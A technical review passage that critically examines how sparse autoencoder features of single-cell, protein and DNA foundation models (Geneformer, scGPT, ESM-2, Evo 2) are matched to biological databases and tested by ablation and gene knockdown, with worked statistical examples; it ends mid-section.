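Existing data would allow a fairer comparison. The atlas also ran the 3,000 Tabula Sapiens cells through Geneformer and trained additional SAEs at four layers on an even mixture of these cells and K562 cells. A researcher could train both models' SAEs on the Tabula Sapiens cells alone, with dictionaries of equal size, and limit the gene lists to genes that both models received. The researcher would still have to estimate a separate null rate for each model.

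Rates from different studies are even harder to compare:

| Features | Gene list | Databases | Annotation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer gene positions (atlas) | Top 20 | Five | 52.4% |
| scGPT gene positions (atlas) | Top 20 | Five | 31.0% |
| Geneformer cell embeddings (2024) | Differential expression | Gene Ontology | 75% |
| AIDO.Cell gene positions (2026) | Length set by participation ratio | Gene Ontology | 64% |

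Geneformer's reported annotation rate is 52.4% or 75%, depending on the study. The higher figure comes from *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, which matched features against only one database. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* also used one database and reports a higher rate than the atlas, which used five. The cells, the type of activation and the method of building gene lists evidently matter more here than the number of databases, so it would be a mistake to rank the three models by these rates.

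### Features without a match

Nearly half of Geneformer's active features, about 39,000, match nothing in the databases. They could be noise, or they could respond to a single gene, to genes that few biologists have studied, or to a real process that no database includes. Kendiukhov used two methods to examine the unmatched features in four layers.

One was to cluster them by the overlap between their gene lists. If several unmatched features share many genes, those genes may form a programme that the databases lack. Only 2% to 3% of the unmatched features formed such clusters:

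| Layer | Unmatched features | In gene-list clusters | In a module with matched features | In no module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,906 | 48 | 1,876 (98.4%) | 30 |
| 5 | 2,193 | 69 | 2,090 (95.3%) | 103 |
| 11 | 2,015 | 47 | 1,984 (98.5%) | 28 |
| 17 | 2,426 | 58 | 2,334 (96.2%) | 75 |

According to the atlas, the clusters include ones for ribosomal proteins and mitochondrial complex assembly. This is unexpected, because the databases cover both subjects well. The lists in these clusters may share too few of the relevant genes to reach significance, or the annotation procedure may have missed matches it should have found. Anyone with the lists could quickly check whether some features are unmatched only because the test failed.

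The other approach was guilt by association, which asks whether unmatched features are active at the same positions as matched ones. The atlas measures this with pointwise mutual information (PMI). If $P(i)$ is the share of positions at which feature $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ the share at which $i$ and $j$ are both active, then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} .$$

Two independent features that are each active at 1% of positions would both be active at 0.01% of them. If the actual figure is 0.08%, eight times as high, the PMI is 3. The atlas links two features when their PMI exceeds the threshold for p < 0.001 under permutation. It then divides the network into modules, which are groups of features with many links among themselves. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unmatched features are in a module that also contains matched ones.

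Sharing a module with a matched feature is weak evidence that an unmatched feature carries biology, because the modules are so large. The first layer has only six, and the smallest contains 144 features. Since 59% of the features in that layer have a match, a module of that size is practically certain to include some of them. Any unmatched feature in a module therefore shares it with a matched one, whatever the unmatched feature responds to. Kendiukhov acknowledges that shared membership may be nearly unavoidable, since 6 to 12 modules cover 96% to 99.5% of all features.

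Even features that are pure noise might be placed in modules. Suppose the threshold lets through 0.1% of unrelated pairs. A feature unrelated to all the others has 4,607 possible partners, so it would have 4.6 links by chance on average, and the probability of having none is about 1%. If one link is enough to place a feature in a module, about 99% of unrelated features would be in one, slightly more than the 98.4% of unmatched features in the first layer. The atlas interprets most unmatched features as something other than random noise, though they may not be biologically meaningful either. Under these assumptions, module membership does not establish that they are not noise.

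Combined across the four layers, Kendiukhov's counts give a total of only 274 active features that belong to no module. Of these, 236 (86%) have no database match, compared with 47% of all active features. Features that are rarely active alongside others are therefore less likely to match a term. Some of them may be noise, or they may respond to one or two genes and have nearly arbitrary gene lists.

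The atlas also set a target for at least 10% of the unmatched features to form clusters. Only 2% to 3% did, which missed the target. The atlas still counts the target as partly met, based on the 95% to 98.5% in modules, and explains the substitution in a note.

Features without annotations may still matter to the model's computation. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping*, Kendiukhov traced the effects of the active features in layer 5 and concluded that unannotated features dominate the network of connections. The evidence for dominance is thin, since eight of the 20 most connected features (40%) were unannotated, compared with 48% of all active features in that layer. But the result does show that unannotated features can be highly connected, and a study limited to annotated features would have missed these eight.

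### Technical signals among the features

Some features may match a database because of how the laboratory handled the cells, and the atlas does not try to separate such technical effects from biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports finding both biological and technical signals with SAEs trained on scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation. The technical signals appeared even in models that had not been fine-tuned for a particular task. The models also encode this information differently, which is another reason to be careful when comparing their annotation rates.

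A feature that tracks a technical artifact can receive a convincing biological label. For example, breaking a tissue into single cells can damage them, and damaged cells often have an unusually high share of mitochondrial RNA. A feature that tracks this damage would have mitochondrial genes at the top of its list and could match a term for energy production. The overlap would be real and might recur in many datasets. For *Causal circuit tracing*, Kendiukhov excluded cells with mitochondrial content of 10% or more, which removes the worst cases but not milder differences between the remaining cells.

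The workshop study also intervened on SAE features to reduce unwanted technical effects in the models' output while preserving the main biological signal. Someone who relied only on database labels could choose the wrong features for this, because a label describes a list of genes, not why the feature is active. A better test is to compare the feature's activity between batches of the same cell type. If the activity changes with the batch but not with the cell type, the label is probably misleading.

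An earlier version of the study, limited to scGPT and scFoundation, found that many features capture information about cell types across several datasets but often do not unify it into one general representation. The same cell type may therefore activate partly different features depending on which study the cells came from. The Geneformer labels in the atlas come from one cell line in one experiment. The atlas reports that the K562 SAEs generalise to other tissues, based on evidence that their features distinguish cell types in Tabula Sapiens. A feature can distinguish cell types and still have different top genes in the new cells. Checking the labels would require rebuilding each gene list from the Tabula Sapiens cells and counting how many features match the same terms again.

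## Matching features of protein and DNA models

Researchers who study protein and DNA models can often match features to annotations without first making a gene list. The tokens in these models are amino acids or DNA bases, so a feature is active at particular positions in a sequence, and some databases annotate those same positions. For example, Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, might list amino acids 40 to 289 of a protein as a kinase domain, the part that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. A feature matches an annotation if it tends to be active where the annotation applies.

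### Scoring a match by position

Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that have the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated positions at which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Suppose a set of proteins contains ten kinase domains of 250 amino acids each. A feature is active at 24 positions: two in each of nine domains, and six outside them. Its precision is 18/24, or 0.75, but its recall is only 18/2,500, or 0.007, so its F1 is 0.014. This score makes the feature look useless, even though it is active in nine of the ten domains.

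Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, had this problem with a feature that is active on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011. They therefore calculate precision per amino acid but recall per domain, and count a domain as found if the feature is active on at least one position in it. With this method, the recombinase feature has a recall of 1, and the kinase feature in the example has a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82.

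The score also depends on how strong an activation must be to count as active. The kinase feature might give these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Active positions | Inside a kinase domain | Domains found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 18 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

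Counting recall per domain makes the score lenient towards broad features. If a feature finds every domain, a precision just above one third is enough for an F1 above 0.5, so nearly two-thirds of its active positions can lie outside the concept. *InterPLM* contains a mild example. Three features match the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take up nutrients, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to these receptors; the other two are also active on other barrel-shaped proteins, so "beta barrel" would describe them better.

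### How InterPLM annotates features

InterPLM applies this score to ESM-2, a transformer that learned from protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. Simon and Zou used the smallest version, which has 8 million parameters and six layers, and represents each amino acid by 320 numbers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run 5 million proteins from ESM-2's training data through the model, and train SAEs with 10,240 features on the activations of each layer.
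2. Scale each feature so that its highest activation in a sample of Swiss-Prot is 1, and mark where it is active at thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
3. Draw 50,000 random Swiss-Prot proteins and split them at random into a validation half and a test half.
4. Calculate the F1 of every feature with each of 433 concepts, such as domains, binding sites and chemical modifications, and keep the best threshold for each pair.
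5. Count a feature as matched if its F1 with some concept is above 0.5 in the validation half and the same pair is above 0.5 again in the test half.

Simon and Zou also used Swiss-Prot to choose the SAEs. They trained 20 for each layer and kept the one with the best average match to the concepts in part of the validation half. Because this favors SAEs that agree with the database, the separate test half is more important.

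Each feature gets 433 × 5 = 2,165 scores, and the best of many scores usually overstates the match. In a smaller example with 20 proteins and one score per protein, a feature is active in ten proteins chosen at random, and a concept applies to ten. The F1 is then the number of shared proteins divided by ten, which averages 0.5. One concept has a 1.2% probability of scoring 0.8 or more, but with 100 independent concepts, the probability that at least one does is 69%. Trying several thresholds raises this further. If the researcher then tests the highest-scoring concept on 20 new proteins, its expected score is 0.5 again.

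With 25,000 proteins, chance is unlikely to shift scores this much, but smaller shifts can still help borderline pairs pass. Suppose a pair has a true F1 of 0.45, and its score in each half varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. It would pass in one half about 16% of the time, but in both halves only about 2.5% of the time. For a fair test, the researcher has to carry over both the concept and the threshold from the validation half.

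### Neurons and a shuffled model

Simon and Zou ran the same analysis on ESM-2's neurons and on a version of the model in which they had shuffled the values within each set of weights. These are the highest counts for any layer:

| | SAE features | Neurons | SAE features of the shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| With a match | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Share with a match | 25% | 14% | 0% |
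| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

About 25% of the SAE's features match a concept, compared with 14% of the layer's neurons. The counts, 2,548 features and 46 neurons, are much further apart, mostly because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. Simon and Zou describe the difference in counts as dramatic and as strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition. The SAE features do cover far more concepts, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to cover each one.

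The comparison may also underestimate how well neurons match concepts. Simon and Zou scaled each neuron's values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. A neuron that usually has a mid-range value would then be "active" almost everywhere at the two lowest thresholds, and a neuron whose value falls when a concept is present could not match that concept.

The annotation studies of single-cell models lack a control like the shuffled model. Its SAEs found no Swiss-Prot concepts, but they found hundreds of features for individual amino acids. The matches in the real model therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned. This may not hold for Geneformer or scGPT, because a gene has its own database annotations, whereas a single amino acid gives little information about its domain.

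Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProtSAE* that single SAE features often mix several concepts, and they propose training SAEs with semantic guidance. If that guidance came from the same annotations that a researcher later used for scoring, a high score would partly result from the guidance itself.

### Whole proteins and Gene Ontology

Gene Ontology (GO) assigns terms to whole proteins rather than positions, so comparing features with GO requires one activation per protein. Onkar Gujral, Mihir Bafna and colleagues linked ESM-2 features to GO terms in a 2025 study. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of an SAE expanding a protein's representation from 480 neurons to about 20,000 nodes. The features most often encoded a protein's family and certain functions.

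The overlap test works here with proteins in place of genes. The "list" contains the proteins on which the feature is most active, and the background is all the proteins in the sample. Comparing 20,000 features with the 39,906 terms of a recent GO release takes about 800 million tests, and correcting for that many means a single match would need a p-value below about $6 \times 10^{-11}$.

Large samples reach that threshold easily, although it sounds strict. Suppose that, out of 50,000 proteins, 40 are on a feature's list and 500 are annotated with a term. The expected overlap by chance is 0.4 proteins, and an overlap of ten already has a p-value of around $10^{-11}$. Even a p-value this small does not show why the 40 proteins resemble each other.

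### Labels written by language models

Swiss-Prot concepts cover less than 20% of InterPLM's features across all layers. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of about 40 proteins for each feature. The table listed each protein's Swiss-Prot annotations, how active the feature was on that protein, and at which amino acids it was active. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest activation on each protein in a separate set. For 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

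This check is reasonable, but it doesn't test everything in the descriptions. According to one description, a feature detects the metal-binding amino acids in a short pattern called the Nudix box. That description's correlation is 0.98, but Claude had to predict only the highest activation in each protein, not where it occurs. Claude also received the new proteins' names, families and functions, so a description that named the right family could score well even if it gave the wrong positions.

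Simon and Zou selected proteins from every level of activation, with extra ones from the top level and some with no activation. A sparse feature would not activate on most proteins in a random sample, so the correlation could be quite different. The study also excluded features with too few strongly activating proteins, so the result doesn't cover the rarest features.

The accuracy of a description was almost uncorrelated with the feature's Swiss-Prot score (0.11). Simon and Zou take this as a sign that Claude can describe features the database does not cover. It could also mean that the two scores measure different things, since description accuracy concerns whole proteins and the Swiss-Prot score concerns individual positions within them.

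Gujral and colleagues also used Claude to label features. In *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, James Fraser, a biophysicist who was not involved in the study, told Lius that it reveals a lot about what the models detect. But he questioned how practical "AI interpreting AI" is, because it remains very hard to tell directly what the features represent.

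### Related proteins share their labels

The most important confounder for protein models is homology, or descent from a common ancestor. Related proteins have similar sequences and usually similar functions and annotations. A feature that detects a family's typical sequence will therefore match every term that applies to the family, whether the term describes its chemical activity, the process it takes part in or its location in the cell.

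The overlap test counts each related protein as separate evidence. Suppose all 40 proteins on a feature's list come from one family, and the whole family is annotated with a term that covers 500 of the 50,000 proteins. The p-value is about $10^{-81}$. But the proteins may share the term because their ancestor had the function, or because curators and software copied the annotation from one relative to the others. If the family counted as one observation, the chance that it would have the term would be about 500/50,000, or 1%.

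Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found that ESM-2 represents proteins with a mixture of generic and family-specific features. A feature specific to kinases is a real finding about the model, and "kinase family" would be an accurate label for it. The label "phosphate transfer" would claim more, because it implies that the feature responds to the function itself rather than to membership in the family.

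Some proteins can help show whether a feature tracks an activity or a protein family. Pseudokinases are shaped like kinases but have lost most or all kinase activity, so a feature for that activity should be weaker on them. Unrelated proteins with the same function can also help. For example, the peptidase families S1 and S8 cut other proteins using the same three amino acids, but evolved this mechanism independently. InterPLM features match both families. A feature for the shared mechanism should be active in both, while a family feature should be active in only one.

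Reviewers of *InterPLM* on the open-review site PREreview ask whether features for binding sites change in related proteins that have lost the function, and whether the proteins that activate one feature have similar sequences. They also question how useful the features are for finding missing annotations. One feature was active on a protein without a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and Simon and Zou confirmed the motif in another database, InterPro. The reviewers point out that BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, could probably have found it too. Copying the label of the most similar protein is therefore a sensible baseline for claims that a feature has found a missing annotation.

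Studying mutations of a single protein also holds the family constant, because changing one amino acid leaves nearly all of the sequence the same. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* labels features from annotations of individual positions, then compares them with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a labelled feature, the more function the protein lost. This is better evidence than another database match, but harmful mutations might disturb many of ESM-2's features at once. Comparing the labelled features with features that have unrelated labels would show whether the effect is specific.

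### Splitting by sequence similarity

A random split, like the one in *InterPLM*, puts related proteins in both the validation and test halves. If a family has five members in the sample, a member in the test half has a 94% chance of having at least one relative in the validation half, and for large families this is practically certain. The test half therefore shows whether a match holds for new members of the same families, which guards against matches that arise by chance but not those that arise from homology.

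The usual control is to group the proteins by sequence similarity, for example at 30% identical amino acids, and place each group entirely in one half of the data. The researcher chooses the concept and threshold in one half and scores them in the other. A feature that detects only one family will then fail unless the concept is that family, but a feature that detects a function shared by several families can still pass.

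The strength of the evidence from a split depends on the similarity cut-off. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), groups the genomes of phages (viruses that infect bacteria) at 95% identity and keeps each group on one side of the split. It splits bacteria by genus. Two phages with 90% identical DNA could still end up on opposite sides, so the phage split mainly keeps near-copies together.

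Some datasets, such as those of nanobodies (small antibody fragments), cannot be split cleanly because all the proteins have the same basic structure. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, used a benchmark's existing split and reported how similar the sequences in its parts are, so readers can at least judge the overlap. Even with a clean split, ESM-2 may have seen relatives of every protein during training, so the split tests whether the label generalises, not whether the model does.

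### More databases and a structural check

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, examine a feature in three ways. They compare it with more than 20 annotation sources, including hierarchical ones. They align the three-dimensional structures of the regions where the feature is active in different proteins, to see whether they have the same shape. They also have a language model write a description of the feature.

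Using more sources can by itself raise the annotation rate. The structural check avoids this problem because it doesn't need labels. Silberg and colleagues applied it to metagenomic proteins, which are encoded by DNA from environmental samples and often have no annotation. Of 10,240 features, 615 (6%) were active on consistently similar structures in these proteins. They could use these features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to ones biologists had already characterised.

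The 6% is not comparable with the 25% of features that match a concept in one layer of *InterPLM*, because the two figures measure different things. A feature that responds to a real chemical property would fail the structural check if that property occurs in many shapes.

Combining databases with structure also revealed gaps in the databases. Silberg and colleagues identified at least 491 proteins that have the recognisable shape but lack a label in CATH, a classification of protein structures. An apparent false positive can therefore be a missing annotation, so precision calculated from a database is sometimes too low. But related proteins tend to keep the same shape even after their sequences have diverged, so structural agreement does not rule out homology. These results come from the database and structural comparisons, so they are not evidence that the language model's descriptions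 are accurate.

### The prophage feature in Evo 2

The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 trained an SAE on it and associated one feature, number 19746, with prophages across bacteria and archaea. A prophage is a phage genome that has inserted itself into the DNA of a bacterium. Another group, Lindsey and colleagues, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, containing 386 prophages that experts had already located.

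In some genomes, the feature was clearly active in the prophages and inactive elsewhere. In others, it had background noise or was active in scattered places unrelated to any prophage. Selecting a few genomes could therefore make the label look either excellent or wrong.

To measure overall performance, Lindsey and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of all four possible outcomes. With $TP$ and $FP$ for true and false positives, and $TN$ and $FN$ for true and false negatives, it is

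$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a small neural network classifier that used Evo 2's activations. The best conventional tool, geNomad, scored 0.794. The feature did well for a single SAE direction, considering that the classifier was trained on labelled examples of phage and bacterial DNA.

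But the feature reached 0.636 only after Lindsey and colleagues had adjusted its scores to each genome's average, smoothed them along the DNA, merged nearby regions and removed short ones. The same kind of processing raised the classifier from 0.439 to 0.680, a far larger change than the gap between the classifier and the feature. Adjusting to each genome's average probably helps most where the background is high, and a high background was one of the feature's problems. Lindsey and colleagues also searched for the best processing settings for each model and do not describe a separate set of genomes for that search, so the reported results may be somewhat too high.

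Scanning whole genomes is also harder than sorting selected fragments, partly because most bacterial DNA is not prophage. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of prophage fragments and 5% of other fragments. Its precision is 95% in a test with equal numbers of both, but 36% in a genome where 3% of the fragments are prophage. The other fragments in a real genome can also be harder to distinguish from prophage. For 2,000-base fragments, the Evo 2 classifier's false positive rate was 4.4% on selected bacterial DNA but 12.5% in the genome scan before processing.

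Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the feature's performance is uneven because Evo 2 may have learned too little about some groups of bacteria, or because it may spread the prophage signal over several features, of which 19746 is one. The label may also be too narrow. When they examined 305 regions that at least two models had flagged outside the known prophages, they judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Many of the others had only weak phage signals or were other mobile elements, which are stretches of DNA that can move between genomes and share some genes with phages. If feature 19746 is also active on these elements, "mobile DNA" might be a more accurate label than "prophage". Checking this would require comparing the feature's activations with a catalogue of the mobile elements in each genome.

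## Testing a label by ablation and gene knockdown

A database match is a correlation between the genes on which a feature is active and the genes in a term. It doesn't show whether the model uses the feature to make predictions about those genes, or whether the genes control one another in real cells. Researchers can investigate the model by ablation, switching a feature off and observing how the output changes. They can investigate the cells by knockdown, lowering the activity of one gene in the laboratory and measuring what happens to the others. Kendiukhov has tried both methods with Geneformer, and ablation with scGPT.

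### Switching off one feature

For the atlas, Kendiukhov selected 50 richly annotated features from layer 11 of Geneformer and switched each one off in 200 cells. The procedure passes the layer's activations through the SAE, sets the chosen feature to zero, and hands the decoded result to layers 12 to 17 in place of the original. These layers then produce logits, the scores from which the model predicts genes. If the model uses an "endocytosis" feature as its label suggests, switching it off should change the logits more at the positions of endocytosis genes than elsewhere. The specificity ratio compares the two:

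$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{term}}|}{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{other}}|} .$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{term}}$ is the average change in logits at genes in the feature's term, and $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$ is the average change at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. The ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features and exceeded 10 for six.

The highest ratios say more about the denominator than about the feature, as four examples show:

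| Label | Change at term genes | Change at other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell differentiation (negative regulation) | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| Breakdown of faulty proteins (ERAD) | −0.129 | −0.001 | 108.1 |
| Mitotic spindle (feature 4516) | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 |
| Mitotic spindle (feature 1023) | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

Feature 1023 has by far the largest effect on its term's genes but the lowest ratio of the four. The ratio averages signed changes, so increases and decreases cancel before the division. If an ablation raised half of the other logits by 0.5 and lowered the rest by 0.5, the denominator would be zero and the ratio infinite, even though every prediction had changed. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this.

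The atlas also reports that the average change at term genes (−0.116) was 23 times the average elsewhere (−0.005). Feature 1023 alone contributes −0.056 (−2.799/50) to the first average, nearly half of it. It contributes −0.007 to the second, which is larger in magnitude than the average itself, so the other 49 features must have had a slightly positive average. The median ratio is a better guide because no single feature can change it much.

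### Why a ratio above one is expected

Setting a feature to zero directly changes the activations only at positions where the feature was active. The annotation procedure picked the term because the feature is active on some of the term's genes. Ablation should therefore affect those genes somewhat more than others, simply because of how the feature was labeled.

Suppose a cell supplies 2,000 genes and a feature is active on 14 of them, which is the average for Geneformer. Its term has 50 genes in this cell. Suppose also that the ablation changes the logits by the same amount at all 14 genes and has no effect anywhere else. If one of the 14 belongs to the term, the ratio is

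$$\frac{1/50}{13/1{,}950} = 3.0 ,$$

and if three do, it is 10.6. A ratio of 2.36 needs only 0.8 term genes per cell on average, against 0.35 by chance. In this example the model doesn't use the feature for anything beyond the genes on which it is active, yet the ratio looks like evidence of a specific biological role.

One control is to measure changes only at genes where the feature is inactive. Any change there must come from other positions, because later layers carry information from one gene to another. If inactive genes from the term changed more than inactive genes outside it, that would be good evidence that the model uses the feature to predict the rest of the process. Another control is to subtract a random vector of the same length, instead of the feature's own, wherever the feature was active. If that also gave a ratio of about 2.4, the ratio would reflect only where the feature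 is active. The language-model experiment that removed 150 features per layer used a related control, features with similar activity but different labels. The atlas reports no such comparison, so its ratio of 2.36 could arise because the model uses the feature to predict the rest of the process or only because of where the feature is active.

The SAE also introduces reconstruction error. At layer 11 it reproduces 81.6% of the variance in the activations, so replacing them with its reconstruction changes the model's computation even if no feature is set to zero. The ablated run should therefore be compared with a run that uses the SAE's full reconstruction. In *Causal circuit tracing*, Kendiukhov describes an intervention in which this error largely cancels out, but the atlas does not describe its reference run. If that run used the original activations, the error would add changes at all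 positions and could push the ratio towards 1.

For scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov suggests that the input was responsible. The stored data no longer contained the cells' expression values, so every gene received a placeholder value of 1.0. This is plausible, since scGPT could not distinguish strongly expressed genes from barely expressed ones, and a feature may have been active on different genes from those that gave it its label. The Tabula Sapiens cells are public, so the test would be easy to repeat with real values. Until that is done, the 0.98 is not much evidence about scGPT either way.

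### Reading cells after a knockdown

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) directs a protein to a chosen gene, where it blocks the cell from copying the gene into RNA. The screen that supplied the atlas's K562 control cells did this for about 2,000 genes, one per cell. If a transcription factor activates a gene, knocking down the factor should lower that gene's expression. The atlas used the screen in three steps:

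1. Run 20 cells from each knockdown through Geneformer and calculate the features of layer 11.
2. Compare each feature's activation with 100,000 gene positions from control cells. The feature "responds" if a rank test is significant at an FDR of 5% and the effect size exceeds 0.5.
3. If the knocked-down gene is a transcription factor, test whether the top genes of the responding features include unusually many of its targets in TRRUST.

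Kendiukhov tested 100 knockdowns, including 48 of transcription factors in TRRUST. At least one feature responded in 92 of the 100, and on average about 2.5 of some 4,600 features responded. But the responding features matched the factor's recorded targets for only three of the 48 factors (6.2%). Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer detects the change in the cell's state but encodes little information about which genes a factor regulates.

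The 92% figure needs its own baseline. A knockdown lowers the targeted gene's rank in Geneformer's input or removes the gene, so a feature that is active on that gene can respond without reflecting any downstream effect of the knockdown. The test also compares gene positions rather than cells. Twenty cells supply about 40,000 positions, and a peculiarity of one cell, such as its stage in the cell cycle, can affect thousands of them. The atlas does not report a suitable null control, which would repeatedly draw 20 unperturbed cells at random and count how often at least one feature responds.

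### What three out of 48 can show

The atlas's target for the transcription factors was 30%. Three successes out of 48 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%, which is clearly below the target. It is harder to decide whether the shortfall comes from the model or the test.

Suppose a factor regulates 300 genes, TRRUST records 20 of them chosen at random, and a responding feature's top 20 genes are all real targets. With a background of 15,000 genes, two recorded targets among the top 20 would give a p-value of about 0.0003, low enough to survive correction for the roughly 120 feature tests. But the top 20 would include two or more recorded targets only 39% of the time. If half of the top 20 were real targets, which would still be impressive, the chance would drop to 14%. Curators probably record the strongest and best-studied targets first, so the true chance of detection may be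 higher, but a test like this will miss many features that do reflect regulation.

The small number of cells also limits the test. The screen contains more than 300 cells per knockdown on average, but the atlas used only 20. Small shifts in a factor's targets are hard to detect in so few cells, and the minimum effect size excludes some of the shifts that are detected.

A positive control would help locate the problem. The researcher could skip the model, find the genes whose measured expression changed most in the same 20 cells, and test those for TRRUST targets. If only a handful of the 48 factors passed, the data would be too weak to reveal regulation in any model. If 30 passed, the problem would be in Geneformer or the SAE.

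Chance could also explain the three successes. The atlas does not state a threshold or a correction for the last step. At an uncorrected 5% level, a factor with 20 recorded targets would pass if just one of them appeared on a feature's list (p = 0.026). With 2.5 responding features per factor, about three of the 48 factors would then pass by chance. This would further weaken the evidence for regulation, but it would also mean that the 6.2% does not measure how much the model has learned.

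Kendiukhov considered one alternative, that an SAE trained only on K562 cells had seen too little variety. An SAE trained on a mixture of K562 and Tabula Sapiens cells gave these results:

| Training cells | Layer | Factors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| K562 | 11 | 3 of 48 |
| K562 and Tabula Sapiens | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| K562 and Tabula Sapiens | 5 | 4 of 48 |
| K562 and Tabula Sapiens | 11 | 5 of 48 |
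| K562 and Tabula Sapiens | 17 | 1 of 48 |

At layer 11, five factors passed that had failed before, and the original three (MAX, PHB2 and SRF) now failed. Unrelated draws would usually show no overlap either, and the difference between three and five is well within chance. The atlas presents the small improvement as proof that Geneformer's representations are the bottleneck. But the second SAE was tested on the same 20 cells per knockdown, with the same gaps in TRRUST, so the test itself could still be the bottleneck. The experiment shows that a clear correspondence between features and recorded targets is uncommon in Geneformer, but not that the model lacks regulatory knowledge.

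### Co-expression or regulation

Attention weights determine how much each gene's position in a transformer draws on every other position, and some researchers read a high weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this reading by predicting which genes change after a knockdown and by recovering the gene pairs listed in TRRUST. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a true case ranks above a false one, and guessing gives 0.5.

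For K562 knockdowns, Geneformer's attention scored 0.704 and plain correlation between genes scored 0.703. A gene's variance alone scored 0.881, although it contains no information about which gene the laboratory had knocked down. Adding attention to simple properties such as variance and average expression did not improve the prediction. This failure is more convincing than the atlas's because the study includes a positive control, in which Kendiukhov planted regulatory links in simulated data. The same analysis found those links easily, raising the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52.

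Variance predicts knockdown results well because highly variable genes are likely to register as changed whichever gene the laboratory knocks down. A method can therefore score well on the knockdown task by identifying genes that are easily disturbed. A real regulatory link can also produce little change in a knockdown, for example if the cell compensates for the loss of the regulator.

Attention did better on the TRRUST pairs, where its AUROC peaked at 0.75 in layer 15. Adjusting for co-expression left 97% of the signal, which suggests that co-expression alone does not explain what late-layer attention contains. But adjusting for properties of individual genes, such as average expression and variance, removed about three-quarters of the above-chance signal in K562 cells, reducing the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54. Attention may partly reflect which kinds of genes tend to be regulators or targets,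 rather than which gene regulates which. A gene list could match a set of TRRUST targets for the same reason.

The study's conclusion changed between versions. The full title of the February 2026 preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), also denies any "unique regulatory signal". The July 2026 journal version claims only that attention adds nothing to the prediction of knockdown effects, and it reports regulatory structure in the late layers. The atlas cites the preprint's stronger claim to support its reading of the knockdown test. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) likewise describes the attention results as showing co-expression rather than regulation. Its broader point, which does not depend on that description, is that interpretability methods study a model,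 so their findings are knowledge about cells only if the model has learned how cells work.

### Shared terms between connected features

Ablation can also test labels against each other. In *Causal circuit tracing*, Kendiukhov switched off 120 Geneformer features one at a time. Two features counted as connected if ablating the earlier one changed the later one by a large amount relative to the variation across 200 cells, and in the same direction in more than 70% of those cells. If the labels are meaningful, connected features should often have related labels.

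The March 2026 preprint reports that 16,507 of 31,176 connections between annotated features, or 52.9%, link two features with at least one term in common. Kendiukhov calls this "far above what would be expected by chance" but gives no figure for chance. The figure could be high, because the 120 features were not typical. The selection score was

$$10\,n_{\text{databases}} + n_{\text{terms}} - \log_{10} p_{\min} ,$$

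which favours features that match many databases and many terms. Suppose there are 5,000 equally common terms and features match them at random. Two features with eight terms each share at least one about 1% of the time. If one of them has 140 terms, the figure is 20%, and if both do, it is 98%. Some of the 120 features do have more than a hundred terms.

The version published in June 2026 adds the missing baseline, the shuffle of term sets that gave 8.5% for Geneformer on K562 cells. Kendiukhov ran it for the other conditions too, and the observed figures changed slightly from the preprint:

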